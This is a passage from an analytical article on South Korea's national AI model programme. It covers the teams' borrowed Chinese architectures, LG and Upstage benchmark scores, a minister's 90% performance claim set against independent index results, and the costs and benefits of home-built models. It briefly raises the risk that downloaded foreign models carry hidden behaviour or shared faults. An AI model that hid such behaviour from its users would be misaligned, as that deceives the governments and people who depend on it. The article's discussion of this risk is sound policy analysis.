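Hubinger expected a state that distrusted foreign AI to train its own system almost exactly as the first developer had. The Korean teams did borrow heavily. Solar Open 2 has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot designed, for every layer of a more standard type. Motif 3 takes some of its structure from DeepSeek V4 but adds a new type of attention, as Raschka explains in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

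However, the two teams took different parts from different developers and added other components, so neither simply repeated a foreign run. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its pretraining took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the total for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

The teams' architectures resemble Chinese ones in some respects, but their weights come from separate training runs. The resemblance is therefore better evidence for shared methods than for shared faults. Nobody has published a comparison of the models' failures with those of Kimi or DeepSeek. Hubinger's argument from caution also looks weaker here, since the ministry could afford to support several teams at once and let them try different designs.

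### How the models compare with foreign ones

LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its second entry, on 9 November. The model scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of office tasks, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The previous version scored 16.9. LG's new model was still about 5 points behind GLM-5.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test.

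LG measured these scores itself. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) also points out that the DeepSeek model was lightweight and that LG published no Korean-language results. In LG's report on version 2.0, the model did worse than Chinese models on a test of specialist knowledge in Korean. This weakens the argument that Korea needs its own model because foreign ones serve Korean users badly.

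The South Korean government plans to launch free public AI services on 15 December, run by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026).

Independent scores look much worse. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use on 2 December, the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had the highest Korean score but took an average of 50 minutes per task, compared with 6.8 minutes for similar models. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* relays these figures from the Korean outlet The Elec.

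These scores do not show that Korean models got worse, because index points are not percentages of ability and the index changed after August. The minister was also describing services, which may include other models and tools, and he gave no test or comparison that would let anyone check the 90%. Under the programme's rules, each service must rely on its own group's Korean models for at least half of its model use and on other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. Foreign models can make up at most 20%, and the government will not pay for that part.

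### Is a weaker national model worth the money?

Korean civil servants can already use Solar Pro 4 on a closed government network to check local ordinances and draft replies to complaints, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on gov't network* (2026). They could not send internal data to outside AI services. A foreign supplier also cannot switch Solar Pro 4 off, whereas Anthropic had to switch off two of its models for foreign customers in June.

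However, Korea could get most of these benefits by downloading Kimi K3 and running it locally. Training its own model also gives Korea a developer it can question about the data and training, and people who know how to build the next version. If China stopped publishing weights, a country that had only downloaded them would have old models and little experience of pretraining. Bae also argues that many industries need models designed for cost, speed, security and specialised work, and that these don't have to match frontier models.

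The independence is incomplete because the teams train on American chips. The money also buys less if people avoid the resulting model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose a frontier model once Korea has one, and doubts that the current project would still be needed. A quota can make a public service use a national model, but the service's users would suffer if the model's answers were worse.

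The ministry itself has doubts about dividing scarce chips among several teams, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). It plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), and will offer the two finalists the first chance to take part. Bae says rapid advances abroad made this necessary. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that Korea lacked a strategy.

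The case for paying for a home-built model is strongest for confidential government work and for keeping people who can train large models. It is much weaker for a general public chatbot, because a downloaded foreign model with some Korean fine-tuning would probably give better answers for less money, if the government could accept the remaining risk of hidden behaviour.
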